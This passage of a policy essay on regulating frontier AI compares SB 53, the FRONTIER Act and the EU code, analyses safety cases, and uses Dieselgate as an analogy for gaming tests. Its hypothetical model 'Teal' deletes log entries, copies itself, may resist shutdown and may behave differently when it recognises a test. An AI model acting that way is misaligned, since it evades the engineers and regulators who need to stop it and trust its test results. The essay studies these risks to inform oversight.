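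Anthropic's framework falls somewhere between the two. Loss of control is one of its four named risks. The system card, a document the developer publishes about a new model, would have to summarise the model's "intended and observed" behaviours.

These differences would determine what Wexcombe had to publish about the four test tasks in which Teal deleted log entries. Under SB 53, Wexcombe would have to include the finding in its transparency report only if it came from a catastrophic-risk assessment under the company's framework. If staff found the deletions in a routine quality check, they could leave them out. An evaluation of Teal's propensities under the EU code should have looked for such behaviour, but most of the report goes to the AI Office, not the public.

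### Following the plan or having a good one

The laws differ mainly in whether they hold a developer to its own plan or set an adequacy standard, which tests whether the safeguards are good enough. SB 53 holds developers to their own plans. Its preamble states that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but its operative sections impose no such duty. Illinois adds an annual audit, which also checks the developer's compliance with its own plan.

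Compliance with a plan is easier to audit. If Wexcombe's framework promises 20 self-copying tests before each release, an auditor can count the tests and compare their dates with the release date. But the law gives developers a reason to write vague plans, because a promise of "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break, and each additional promise gives the government another way to prove a breach. Publishing the plans partly offsets this, since customers, journalists and rival companies can see who has promised least.

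Testing whether commitments are adequate removes the incentive to promise little, but it requires someone who can judge adequacy. Anthropic concedes that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

The FRONTIER Act, the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains both kinds of check and divides them by company size:

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
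| Revenue over the past 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | Annual audit of compliance with its framework | The same audit, plus continuing assessment of adequacy |

The developer hires a third party with relevant expertise to conduct the compliance audit. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework, describes any material deviations and assesses internal controls. The auditor must have access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and a ban on note-taking would make a finding of breach hard to support.

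A very large developer must also hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. To get the licence, the verifier must submit its proposed benchmarks and methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. It then reports on the developer at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to describe the repairs it has made or plans to make, and the verifier has another seven days to give an opinion on whether they are adequate. If new information undermines an earlier finding that the developer's safeguards were acceptable, the verifier must file a further report within seven days.

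The verifier has a reason to be strict, because it can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the fault and recommended a proper fix. But the developer chooses the verifier, so a verifier known for being strict may lose customers. Anthropic's June framework calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

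A larger weakness is that the July bill does not directly penalize a developer for failing the adequacy test. The section on verification allows fines of up to $1 million a day for breaches such as refusing access, failing to respond to a report or misrepresenting the facts. It does not expressly require the developer to make the repairs the verifier recommends, though the Commerce Department's regulations could specify when corrective action becomes mandatory. If the danger is imminent, the verifier must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. A developer with poor safeguards but no imminent danger would mainly face bad publicity. Trahan's revision would close this gap by letting federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards.

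Anthropic's draft requires outside evaluators but gives the government much narrower power to act on their findings. Evaluators would have to report an "imminent enumerated risk" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The June framework listed broader options, including fines for deploying models with inadequately mitigated risks.

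The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. The FRONTIER Act would also make its own emergency power the only way for a federal body to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but unlike the draft, it would let the Secretary act without first persuading a judge.

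### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act's adequacy standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Safeguards meet it if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both.

On the most natural reading, a verifier would compare expected values. Let *B* be the expected benefits of the model, *p* the probability of a catastrophe once the safeguards are in place, and *D* the damage it would do. The model passes if

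*B* > *p* × *D*,

which means that *p* must be smaller than *B*/*D*. Suppose Wexcombe has grown into a very large developer and expects Teal to bring $20 billion in benefits.

| Damage from the catastrophe | Teal passes if the probability is below |
|---|---|
| $1 billion, the level at which the bill starts counting property damage | Any probability, even certainty |
| $100 billion | 20% |
| $10 trillion | 0.2% |

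For smaller catastrophes, Teal passes regardless of its safeguards. For the largest ones, the verifier has to know whether the probability is nearer 0.1% or 1%, and no test of a model can measure such a small probability that precisely. The verifier would also have to choose the size of the worst case, and that choice alone could change the answer.

The benefits are no easier to estimate. The bill doesn't specify whether they include Wexcombe's profits, or whether to subtract what customers could get from a rival's model. Subtracting that might reduce $20 billion to almost nothing. Wexcombe has the sales forecasts and an incentive to be optimistic about them. Because the test compares totals, it also allows a more profitable model to carry more risk.

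Another odd result of comparing totals is that Teal can pass without adopting a safeguard that costs far less than the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a 1% probability. The expected loss is $10 billion, so Teal passes. A $50 million safeguard that cut the probability to 0.1% would reduce the expected loss by $9 billion, but the test doesn't require it. A duty of reasonable care probably would require it.

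A verifier could still apply the standard in clear cases. Teal would fail if it gave usable help with a biological weapon and anyone could get past its filters, because no plausible forecast of benefits would outweigh that risk. A model with modest abilities would clearly pass. For models in between, verifiers will probably rely on something they can check, such as a list of safeguards for each dangerous capability. The bill allows this, because verifiers propose their own methods and the Commerce Department sets minimum requirements for assessments. The legal test would then matter less than the methods the department accepts.

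The standard also has little to do with alignment. A model that regularly deceived its overseers about minor matters would pass as long as the chance of a catastrophe remained low.

### One capability trigger at Wexcombe

Under Wexcombe's framework, if Teal completes all five stages of a self-copying test in at least 10 of 20 attempts, then before using the model further, Wexcombe will move its weights to servers that only six named employees can reach. With this trigger, Wexcombe chooses a capability, sets a level, runs a test, and owes the safeguard if the result reaches that level. People at Wexcombe make decisions at each of these steps, and the laws limit those decisions to different degrees.

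| Decision | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the threshold lies | Developer decides | Developer decides, within federal minimum requirements | Developer decides, but the tiers must be measurable |
| How hard to test | Developer decides | Developer decides, and a verifier reviews the very large developers | Developer must use state-of-the-art methods to draw out abilities |
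| When to test again | Developer explains how it identifies a "substantial" modification | Commerce Department sets the criteria | Developer sets points during development for lighter tests |
| Rewording the framework | Developer publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | The same deadline | Developer sends the update to the AI Office within five business days |

In March, Wexcombe runs the test on a new version of Teal, which completes all five stages in three of 20 attempts. The trigger requires ten, so it does not apply. But a model that succeeds 15% of the time is able to copy itself, and in 30 independent attempts its chance of succeeding at least once would be more than 99%. Wexcombe chose a threshold that measures reliability, although a single success would be enough for an escape. SB 53 allowed that choice, and an auditor checking compliance with the plan would have no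 grounds to object.

The test also gave Teal one hour per attempt and basic tools. An engineer later gives it eight hours and better tools, and Teal succeeds 12 times out of 20. Wexcombe's framework does not specify the time or the tools, so the company can record the March result as official and treat the engineer's work as research. A compliance auditor might list the second test as a concern but could hardly call it a breach. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act could treat the eight-hour result as more realistic and find the safeguards inadequate. The EU code addresses this problem directly by requiring signatories to minimise the risk that a test understates a model's abilities, including when the model deceives the testers.

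Wexcombe could also avoid the trigger through timing. Its staff had used the new version internally for two months before the March test, so a model able to copy itself could have done so before it was tested. SB 53 requires the framework to address internal use, but it requires published results only when the developer deploys the model to others. In April, after release, Wexcombe connects Teal to a cloud-computing service, which might make self-copying much easier. Whether California then requires a new assessment depends on Wexcombe's own definition of a substantial modification. The FRONTIER Act defines one as a significant change in deployment that "necessitates" a catastrophic-risk assessment, which is circular until the Commerce Department issues its criteria.

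Finally, Wexcombe can change the trigger. Suppose the engineer's result worries the managers on 2 May. On 3 May they raise the threshold to 15 successes in 20, and on 4 May they release an upgraded Teal without moving the weights. Under SB 53 they have until 2 June to publish the new wording and a justification, so customers could use the model for almost a month before the public sees the rule it was released under.

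The government could argue that Wexcombe was still bound by the version on its website, because SB 53 requires a developer to comply with a framework that it has also published. The FRONTIER Act supports that argument a little better, since its auditor checks compliance with the framework "published" under the Act. Neither text settles the question. A legislature could settle it with a sentence providing that a weaker threshold applies only to models whose testing begins after the developer publishes it.

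## Safety cases as a legal obligation

The framework laws let Wexcombe set a threshold and then release Teal when the model's official test result fell below it. A duty to submit a safety case would require more of the company. Before each release, it would have to explain, with evidence, why Teal was safe enough for a stated use, and a regulator could refuse to allow the release.

### The parts of a safety case

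*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The writer of a safety case starts with one main claim about one system in one setting, such as "this bridge will carry 40-tonne lorries". The writer then splits it into sub-claims that should together make it true, for example that the girders are strong enough and that the ground will hold the piers. Evidence such as a load test supports each sub-claim, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. Assumptions are statements that the argument needs but the writer does not prove, such as that nobody will drive a 60-tonne lorry across.

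A safety-case duty also moves the burden of proof from the government to the developer. Under a ban, the government must prove that the developer broke the rule, so the model stays on sale if the evidence is inconclusive. Under a safety-case duty, inconclusive evidence is a reason to refuse the release. The developer also pays for testing, which can take thousands of runs to catch a rare fault.

A legislature can also put the burden of proof on the defendant in court. Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and an employer on trial must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. In practice, requiring a safety case shifts the burden to the developer only to the extent that the regulator is willing to reject cases. If the regulator accepts every case, the developer has to do little more than produce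 a document.

### Where the law requires them

The first British safety cases came from 1984 regulations on industrial major-accident hazards, and nuclear power, rail and aviation later adopted the approach, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Offshore oil followed after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Under 1992 regulations, an operator cannot run an offshore installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

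Operators of the most hazardous chemical sites on land must send the regulator a similar document, called a safety report. The regulator examines the report and tells the operator its conclusions, but does not formally accept it. If the safety measures are seriously deficient, the regulator must stop the site operating.

For AI, the choice between these approaches determines whether a system can go on sale while the regulator has a backlog. If the regulator must accept Wexcombe's safety case first, the backlog delays Teal. If the regulator only examines the case, Wexcombe can start selling Teal in the meantime. Requiring acceptance makes more sense for irreversible harms, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, than for false reports about finished work.

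### The case that Teal will not resist shutdown

An insurance company wants Teal to repair faults in its claims software. Teal would run on Wexcombe's servers and work on one of the insurer's test machines, with no internet access. Five named engineers could stop a job, and Wexcombe expects them to do so about 1,200 times in the first year. The main claim is that Teal will not resist shutdown in this deployment. Resisting means taking any step to disable, delay or evade a stop command from one of these engineers.

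| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The stop control works without Teal's cooperation | Design documents, and timings from 300 unannounced drills without a failure | The control turns out to rely on software that Teal can edit |
| Teal cannot change the stop control | Access permissions, and reports from staff who attacked the control using Teal's own privileges | A security flaw that the attackers missed |
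| Nothing Teal has started keeps running after a stop | Tests in which staff planted background programs on the insurer's machine | The insurer gives Teal a second machine |
| Teal does not try to resist | 3,000 test jobs that staff interrupted with a stop command, with no resistance | Teal behaves differently when it recognises a test |

AI companies can already produce some evidence of this kind. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI has a control that stops the output of research workloads within 35 seconds. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on shutdown code in each task. Stop controls can still fail. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who recently left a safety post at OpenAI, cited an incident in which a "kill switch"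 did not stop an agent.

The evidence about the stop control, the permissions and the background programs shows at most that resistance would fail. But a blocked attempt would still make the main claim false, because Wexcombe counted any step towards disabling the control as resistance. The main claim therefore depends on the 3,000 test jobs.

Those jobs are weaker evidence than they seem. If Teal resists a stop command with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no resistance in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 3,000 clean tests rule out rates above about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.1%, the insurer's engineers would meet 1.2 attempts at resistance a year on average, with about a 70% chance of at least one. Wexcombe would need about 360,000 clean tests to show with the same confidence that the yearly chance of an attempt was below 1%.

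Even that calculation assumes that Teal behaves in the test jobs as it will at the insurer, and the case depends on this assumption more than on any other. If Teal recognised nine tests in ten and resisted only when it took the work to be real, 300 of the 3,000 tests would be informative, and they would be consistent with rates of up to 1%. If it recognised them all, the tests would provide no evidence about the rate. Wexcombe could make the assumption more plausible by replaying real jobs as tests and by checking whether Teal's written reasoning mentions being tested, but it could not prove it.

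Wexcombe might instead claim only that resistance will not succeed. The 300 drills without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 1%, so with 1.2 attempts a year, the expected number of successes is at most about 0.012 a year. But this assumes that attempts are unrelated to failures of the stop control. That would be false if the model resisted because it had found a flaw in the control, so this version of the case would depend on the sub-claim that Teal cannot change the control.

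The weaker claim is easier to defend and may be enough to protect the insurer, but it is no longer a claim about alignment, because a thoroughly misaligned model with a good stop control would satisfy it. A statute that requires "a safety case" without specifying the main claim lets developers choose either one, and most would sensibly choose the weaker.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor can check much of this case without understanding Teal. To test completeness, the auditor compares the case with other records. If Wexcombe's own engineers have listed 40 ways in which a stop could fail, the case should give evidence on each one or a reason for leaving it out. To test traceability, the auditor follows each claim back to a dated record about the right version of the right system. If the auditor finds that 2,000 of the test jobs used an older version of Teal, only 1,000 relevant tests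 remain, and the lowest failure rate they can rule out triples to 0.3%.

The auditor can also check whether the evidence exists by opening the raw logs, rerunning a sample of the jobs and calling a drill. These checks would catch fabrication and much carelessness, but would not reveal a hazard that nobody at Wexcombe had listed.

Other parts of the case need judgement. Someone must decide whether the test jobs resemble the insurer's work, whether the sub-claims together establish the main claim, how likely Teal is to recognise a test, and how much remaining risk is tolerable. Competent reviewers could disagree on each. A refusal on these grounds would be harder to defend in court than one based on missing logs, so a cautious regulator may come to refuse only when logs are missing.

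Developers can also game the scope of a safety case. Wexcombe could count a delay only if it lasted more than ten minutes, or write the case for a deployment without internet access and then sell the insurer an upgrade that adds it. An auditor can catch the upgrade by comparing the case with the contract, and the law can make the case lapse when the system's access changes. The regulator would have to decide whether ten minutes is too long.

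### Proposals for AI

Most of this work starts from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which sorts the arguments a developer could make into four types. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy although it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Wexcombe's stop control supports a control argument, and its clean test jobs support a trustworthiness argument. Inability arguments become harder to make as models improve, which pushes developers towards the types that are harder to support.

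The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, outlined what a trustworthiness argument might look like in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). The example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate, in which another AI system points out flaws in its answers. The case rests on four claims: the agent has become good at the debate game, good play implies that it is mostly honest, it will not become much less honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. Buhl and colleagues say that the case depends on unsolved research problems. Nobody has yet shown that skill at debate implies honesty, and a regulator could not accept a real case without that evidence.

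Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who come from older branches of safety engineering, rethink the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They work through an example on deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims but does not.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, brought the idea into company practice. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation to be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well.) Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

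The documentation would cover three technical subjects. For alignment training, developers would repair faulty training environments so that models do not earn high scores by cheating. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they would also track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block progress. Such a threshold is relevant to Wexcombe's weakest assumption, though it works only if developers can detect the recognition. For containment, developers would attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models train, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. For monitoring, they would set deadlines for answering serious alerts, and a run would pause automatically if nobody responded in time.

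In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report published on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 卜 describes OpenAI's rules for approving training runs. A colleague writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

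These are a company's rules for itself, and they cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, so they would not have required Wexcombe's case for the insurer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety cases as already in use and adds a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to customers. OpenAI has also asked for legislation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that the law should make developers monitor for misalignment and "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place", which is close to a safety-case duty, though not called one. Until Congress acts, California law could give the guidelines some legal force. If OpenAI included them in the frontier AI framework it publishes under SB 53, state law would require it to follow them.

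In December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they left open how to enforce the limits and what governments would do. The proposal combines a capability trigger with a safety case, so it has the trigger's weakness. OpenAI favours basing the limits on how well a model predicts text, but its published figures come from internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

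### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known warning about safety cases comes from British military aviation. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in the Nimrod Review of 2009.

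BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer, wrote the Nimrod safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* recounts that the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a "tick-box" exercise. The Haddon-Cave Review found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified when it handed the work over, so the case could have failed a simple completeness check. But the Review also found that QinetiQ, named as independent adviser in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, had signed off the work without reading BAE's reports.

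Defenders of safety cases can reply that the Nimrod safety case was done badly, which doesn't make the method a bad one. Haddon-Cave himself concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. The government kept safety cases and accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to UK MAA (2014), the military's air safety regulator.

The reply is fair, but a law can require a safety case and do much less to ensure that it is written with care. Haddon-Cave (2017) told the nuclear industry that building a safety case can be dull or rewarding, depending on attitude. AI developers also work under different time pressure. The Nimrod safety case was prepared over years for an old aircraft, while frontier developers sometimes release new models within weeks of each other. A team with a launch date has a strong reason to reuse the last safety case and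 change only the model's name.

### Arguing for a conclusion chosen in advance

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to the method itself in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Because of confirmation bias, people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it is not. She thinks safety engineers should look for the ways a system could cause harm. Haddon-Cave found the same fault in military safety cases, whose writers tended to argue that equipment was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", one of the four recommendations the government rejected.

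At Wexcombe, the bias might look like ordinary diligence. For example, Teal might write two more files after the stop command in one of the 3,000 test jobs, and an engineer who expects clean results might decide that the log's clock was wrong, discard the run and repeat it. Counting the run as resistance would cast doubt on the main claim and raise the highest rate consistent with the tests from 0.1% to about 0.16%. Requiring Wexcombe to set its reasons for discarding runs before testing begins would help, and an auditor could check this by looking at dates.

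Any developer that wants approval has this bias, whatever form its paperwork takes. A safety case at least sets out the reasoning, so a critic can attack a particular step. This helps only if a critic reads the safety case, so Leveson's objection is strongest where the regulator lacks the staff to do so.

Leveson also complained that writing about safety cases consisted mostly of opinion and instructions, with little data on whether they prevent accidents. The data are hard to collect because major accidents are rare and governments usually introduce safety cases along with other reforms. When Britain introduced them offshore after Piper Alpha, it also moved offshore safety to a different regulator, so a later improvement could have come from either change. The argument for requiring safety cases from AI developers therefore rests more on the logic of shifting the burden of proof than on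 a measured reduction in accidents. The section on other industries covers the wider record of planning duties, which is somewhat better documented.

One objection specific to AI is that a sufficiently capable model may find a route to harm that is on nobody's list of risks. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi praised OpenAI's guidelines but doubted that meeting all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and worried about a pattern of enumerating risks. A developer could rest more of its case on broad limits, such as having no internet connection, which block routes that nobody has thought of. But such limits make the model less useful, and the case still depends on the limits holding.

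### Making someone argue the other side

The obvious remedy for confirmation bias is to assign someone to argue that the system is unsafe. OpenAI's dissent report does this inside the company. Its writer knows the system well and can produce the report quickly, but works for the same managers as the people who want the run to continue. The senior leaders with vetoes have the same conflict of interest. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold them all.

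Outsiders have less to lose by objecting, though they see less. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement its safety cases, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to assess four claims:

- training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards;
- strong tests do not provoke subversion;
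- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about detection supports the claim about internal use. If a model could plan subversion without leaving readable reasoning, an empty incident log would be weak evidence that it had never tried. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

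A statute could require the opposing argument and bar the developer from choosing the critic. The wording below is the author's own.

> *Draft clause on challenge*
>
> The regulator shall appoint a challenger for each safety case, at the developer's expense. The challenger shall report the strongest reasons to doubt the main claim and each assumption. The developer shall answer every reason in writing, and the regulator shall not accept the case until it has published its view of each answer.

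An inspector could easily see whether the company had left a challenger's objection unanswered. At Wexcombe, the challenger would probably first question the assumption that Teal cannot tell a test from a real job, and the company would need a better answer than another 3,000 tests of the same kind. The last condition also binds the regulator, which would have to defend in public any weak answer it accepted.

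The clause would not stop a challenger from doing a perfunctory review, as QinetiQ did. A regulator could test its challengers by occasionally giving them an old safety case with a known flaw to find. It could also pay a bonus for objections that lead a developer to change the system, although this might encourage trivial objections. The supply of qualified people is a harder limit, because many of those who understand frontier models well enough to challenge a safety case work for the companies that write them.

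## Dieselgate and the gaming of standardised tests

The weakest point in Wexcombe's safety case was the assumption that Teal behaves the same way in a test as it does at work. Emissions regulators made a similar assumption about diesel cars. In the official American test, Volkswagen's diesels from model years 2009 to 2016 met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of gases that harm health. On the road they exceeded it many times over, because their software weakened the emission controls outside the test. American and EU law already banned such software, so the scandal, known as Dieselgate, shows in detail how a ban on cheating a test works in practice.

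### How the software recognised the test

An official emissions test takes place in a laboratory, where the car runs on a dynamometer (a set of rollers) and follows a published sequence of speeds. Using the same sequence for every car makes the results comparable, but publishing it means manufacturers know exactly what the test will look like.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine in 2006 to meet stricter American emission limits. When they realised they could not meet the NOx limit with an engine that would attract enough buyers, they wrote software that checked whether the car was following the published test sequence. During a test, the car ran in a "dyno mode" that met the limit. On the road, it ran in a "street mode" with much weaker emission controls and emitted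 up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on the signals the software used to recognise a test: the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and barometric pressure. Steering is a good clue because a car on rollers can "drive" for miles while nobody turns the wheel. *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations* (Muncrief, German and Schultz, 2016) explains that the software in the larger 3.0-litre engines used a timer that matched the length of the American test and weakened the emission controls when the time ran out.

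Around 2012, parts of some cars began to fail, and engineers suspected that dyno mode was overstressing the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that cars started in street mode and switched to dyno mode only when they detected a test. They also added a feature that detected the steering wheel's angle. Volkswagen installed the change in cars that customers already owned, and its employees told regulators that it was meant to fix durability and emissions problems.

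### Three cars on the road

Volkswagen's problems began with a study of diesel emissions on American roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental research organisation, commissioned it from engineers at West Virginia University. The award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

The engineers fitted a portable analyser to three cars and drove each on five Californian routes that included motorways, cities and steep hills. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported these NOx results, which the table compares with the American limit of 0.0435 grams per kilometre.

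| Car | On the road | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on hills | Not tested |

Thompson and colleagues could rule out some innocent explanations. They found no fault codes in any of the cars. The engines were warm, whereas the laboratory test starts with a cold engine, which normally emits more NOx. On the long trip, car B averaged six times the limit but met it while cruising on flat motorway, so its emissions equipment could work. The researchers warned against generalising from three cars to all diesel cars.

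The road test revealed a gap but not its cause. For more than 18 months, California's air regulator and the EPA asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions, and employees replied with data meant to suggest innocent technical faults. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September. A week later, it announced that its compliance programmes would screen for such defeat devices, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

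The American case covered about 590,000 cars, and Volkswagen acknowledged that some 11 million vehicles worldwide had similar software. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents, and to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil ones. Earlier settlements over the cars and the environmental damage came to another $15.7 billion, which brought the total to $20 billion, or roughly $34,000 for each car in the American case.

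ICCT (2015) notes that American regulators ran confirmatory tests on about 15% of vehicles, a check that the EU lacked. Repeating the official test would not have exposed the software, however, because the same published sequence would have put the car back into dyno mode.

### What the law counts as a defeat device

The American and EU bans use nearly identical words. The US regulation covers a control device that "reduces the effectiveness of the emission control system" in conditions that a driver could reasonably expect in "normal vehicle operation and use". The EU regulation covers "any element of design which senses temperature, vehicle speed" or any other parameter to adjust the emission controls, if it makes them less effective in normal use.

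Neither definition requires the device to detect a test. On a plain reading, a device that weakened a car's emission controls on every cold day could meet both without detecting whether the car was in a laboratory.

Both laws also allow exceptions. A manufacturer may use such a device if:

- it needs the device to protect the vehicle (in the US) or the engine (in the EU) against damage or accident, and the EU adds that the device must serve safe operation;
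- the device works only while the engine is starting; or
- the official test already substantially covers the conditions in which the device operates.

The two systems differed most on disclosure. US rules required manufacturers to list every device that adjusted emission controls, state which parameters it sensed, and justify any device that made the controls less effective. EU rules had no comparable procedure. Volkswagen's representatives told a British parliamentary committee that EU law did not require manufacturers to declare software and did not forbid cars from recognising the test. They also argued that exhaust gas recirculation, which feeds some exhaust back into the engine to reduce NOx, was not part of the emission control system. Muncrief and colleagues point out that recirculation was the main way of controlling NOx in European cars of that generation, so excluding it would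 leave little for the ban to cover.

In the United States, Volkswagen at first denied that the software in its 3.0-litre cars was a defeat device, but it conceded that it had not followed the notification process. It had therefore breached its duty to disclose, even though it could still dispute whether the software met the definition of a defeat device. An auditor can establish that an entry is missing from a list without settling what the software was for.

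### The engine-protection exception

When other manufacturers faced questions after 2015 about high emissions on the road, they relied partly on the exception for protecting the engine. A BMW 320d emitted 154 milligrams of NOx per kilometre in the official test, within the EU limit of 180. When testers drove it at the same speeds on the road with a warm engine, it emitted 428. BMW replied that the car had to reduce exhaust gas recirculation temporarily to protect its parts, partly because the air was only about 10°C. Renault said its system cut back recirculation below 17°C and above 35°C.

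Muncrief and colleagues doubted these explanations on engineering grounds, because a thermostat keeps a running engine at around 90°C whatever the weather. They also calculated that the average temperature in Paris is below 17°C for 83% of the time. On Renault's account, the exception would therefore apply there most of the time.

The Court of Justice of the EU then narrowed the exception. In December 2020 it ruled that preventing an engine from ageing or clogging up was no excuse, and that a device had to protect against "sudden and exceptional damage", as EUobserver reported. In July 2022 the court considered Volkswagen software that kept recirculation fully active only between 15 and 33°C. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Software in diesel vehicles which reduces the effectiveness of the emission control* (2022), a press release on the ruling, sets out three conditions:

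- the device must prevent an immediate risk of damage serious enough to create a specific hazard while someone is driving;
- no other technical solution was available when the authority approved the vehicle; and
- the device must not operate for most of the year in normal driving conditions.

Volkswagen replied that its window actually started at 10°C and that the ruling confirmed its legal position, according to Insurance Journal (2022).

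Volkswagen had installed the software in that case to replace the original illegal software, and Germany's vehicle authority had approved it. In 2025 the court held that such approval does not excuse a manufacturer, because the authority may not have confirmed that the device was lawful (Court of Justice of the EU, *A vehicle manufacturer cannot be exempted from its liability*, 2025). The court had already ruled in 2022 that environmental groups must be able to challenge approvals, which lets outsiders question the regulator's judgement as well as the manufacturer's (Court of Justice of the EU, *Approved environmental associations must be able to bring legal proceedings*, 2022).

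### Purpose or effect

The English High Court interpreted the same EU definition much more narrowly in *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation*, its judgment of 10 July 2026 on claims by about 1.6 million people against several manufacturers. It held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and operate "with the purpose" of making the emission controls work better during it. Showing that a car's controls worked less well on the road was not enough.

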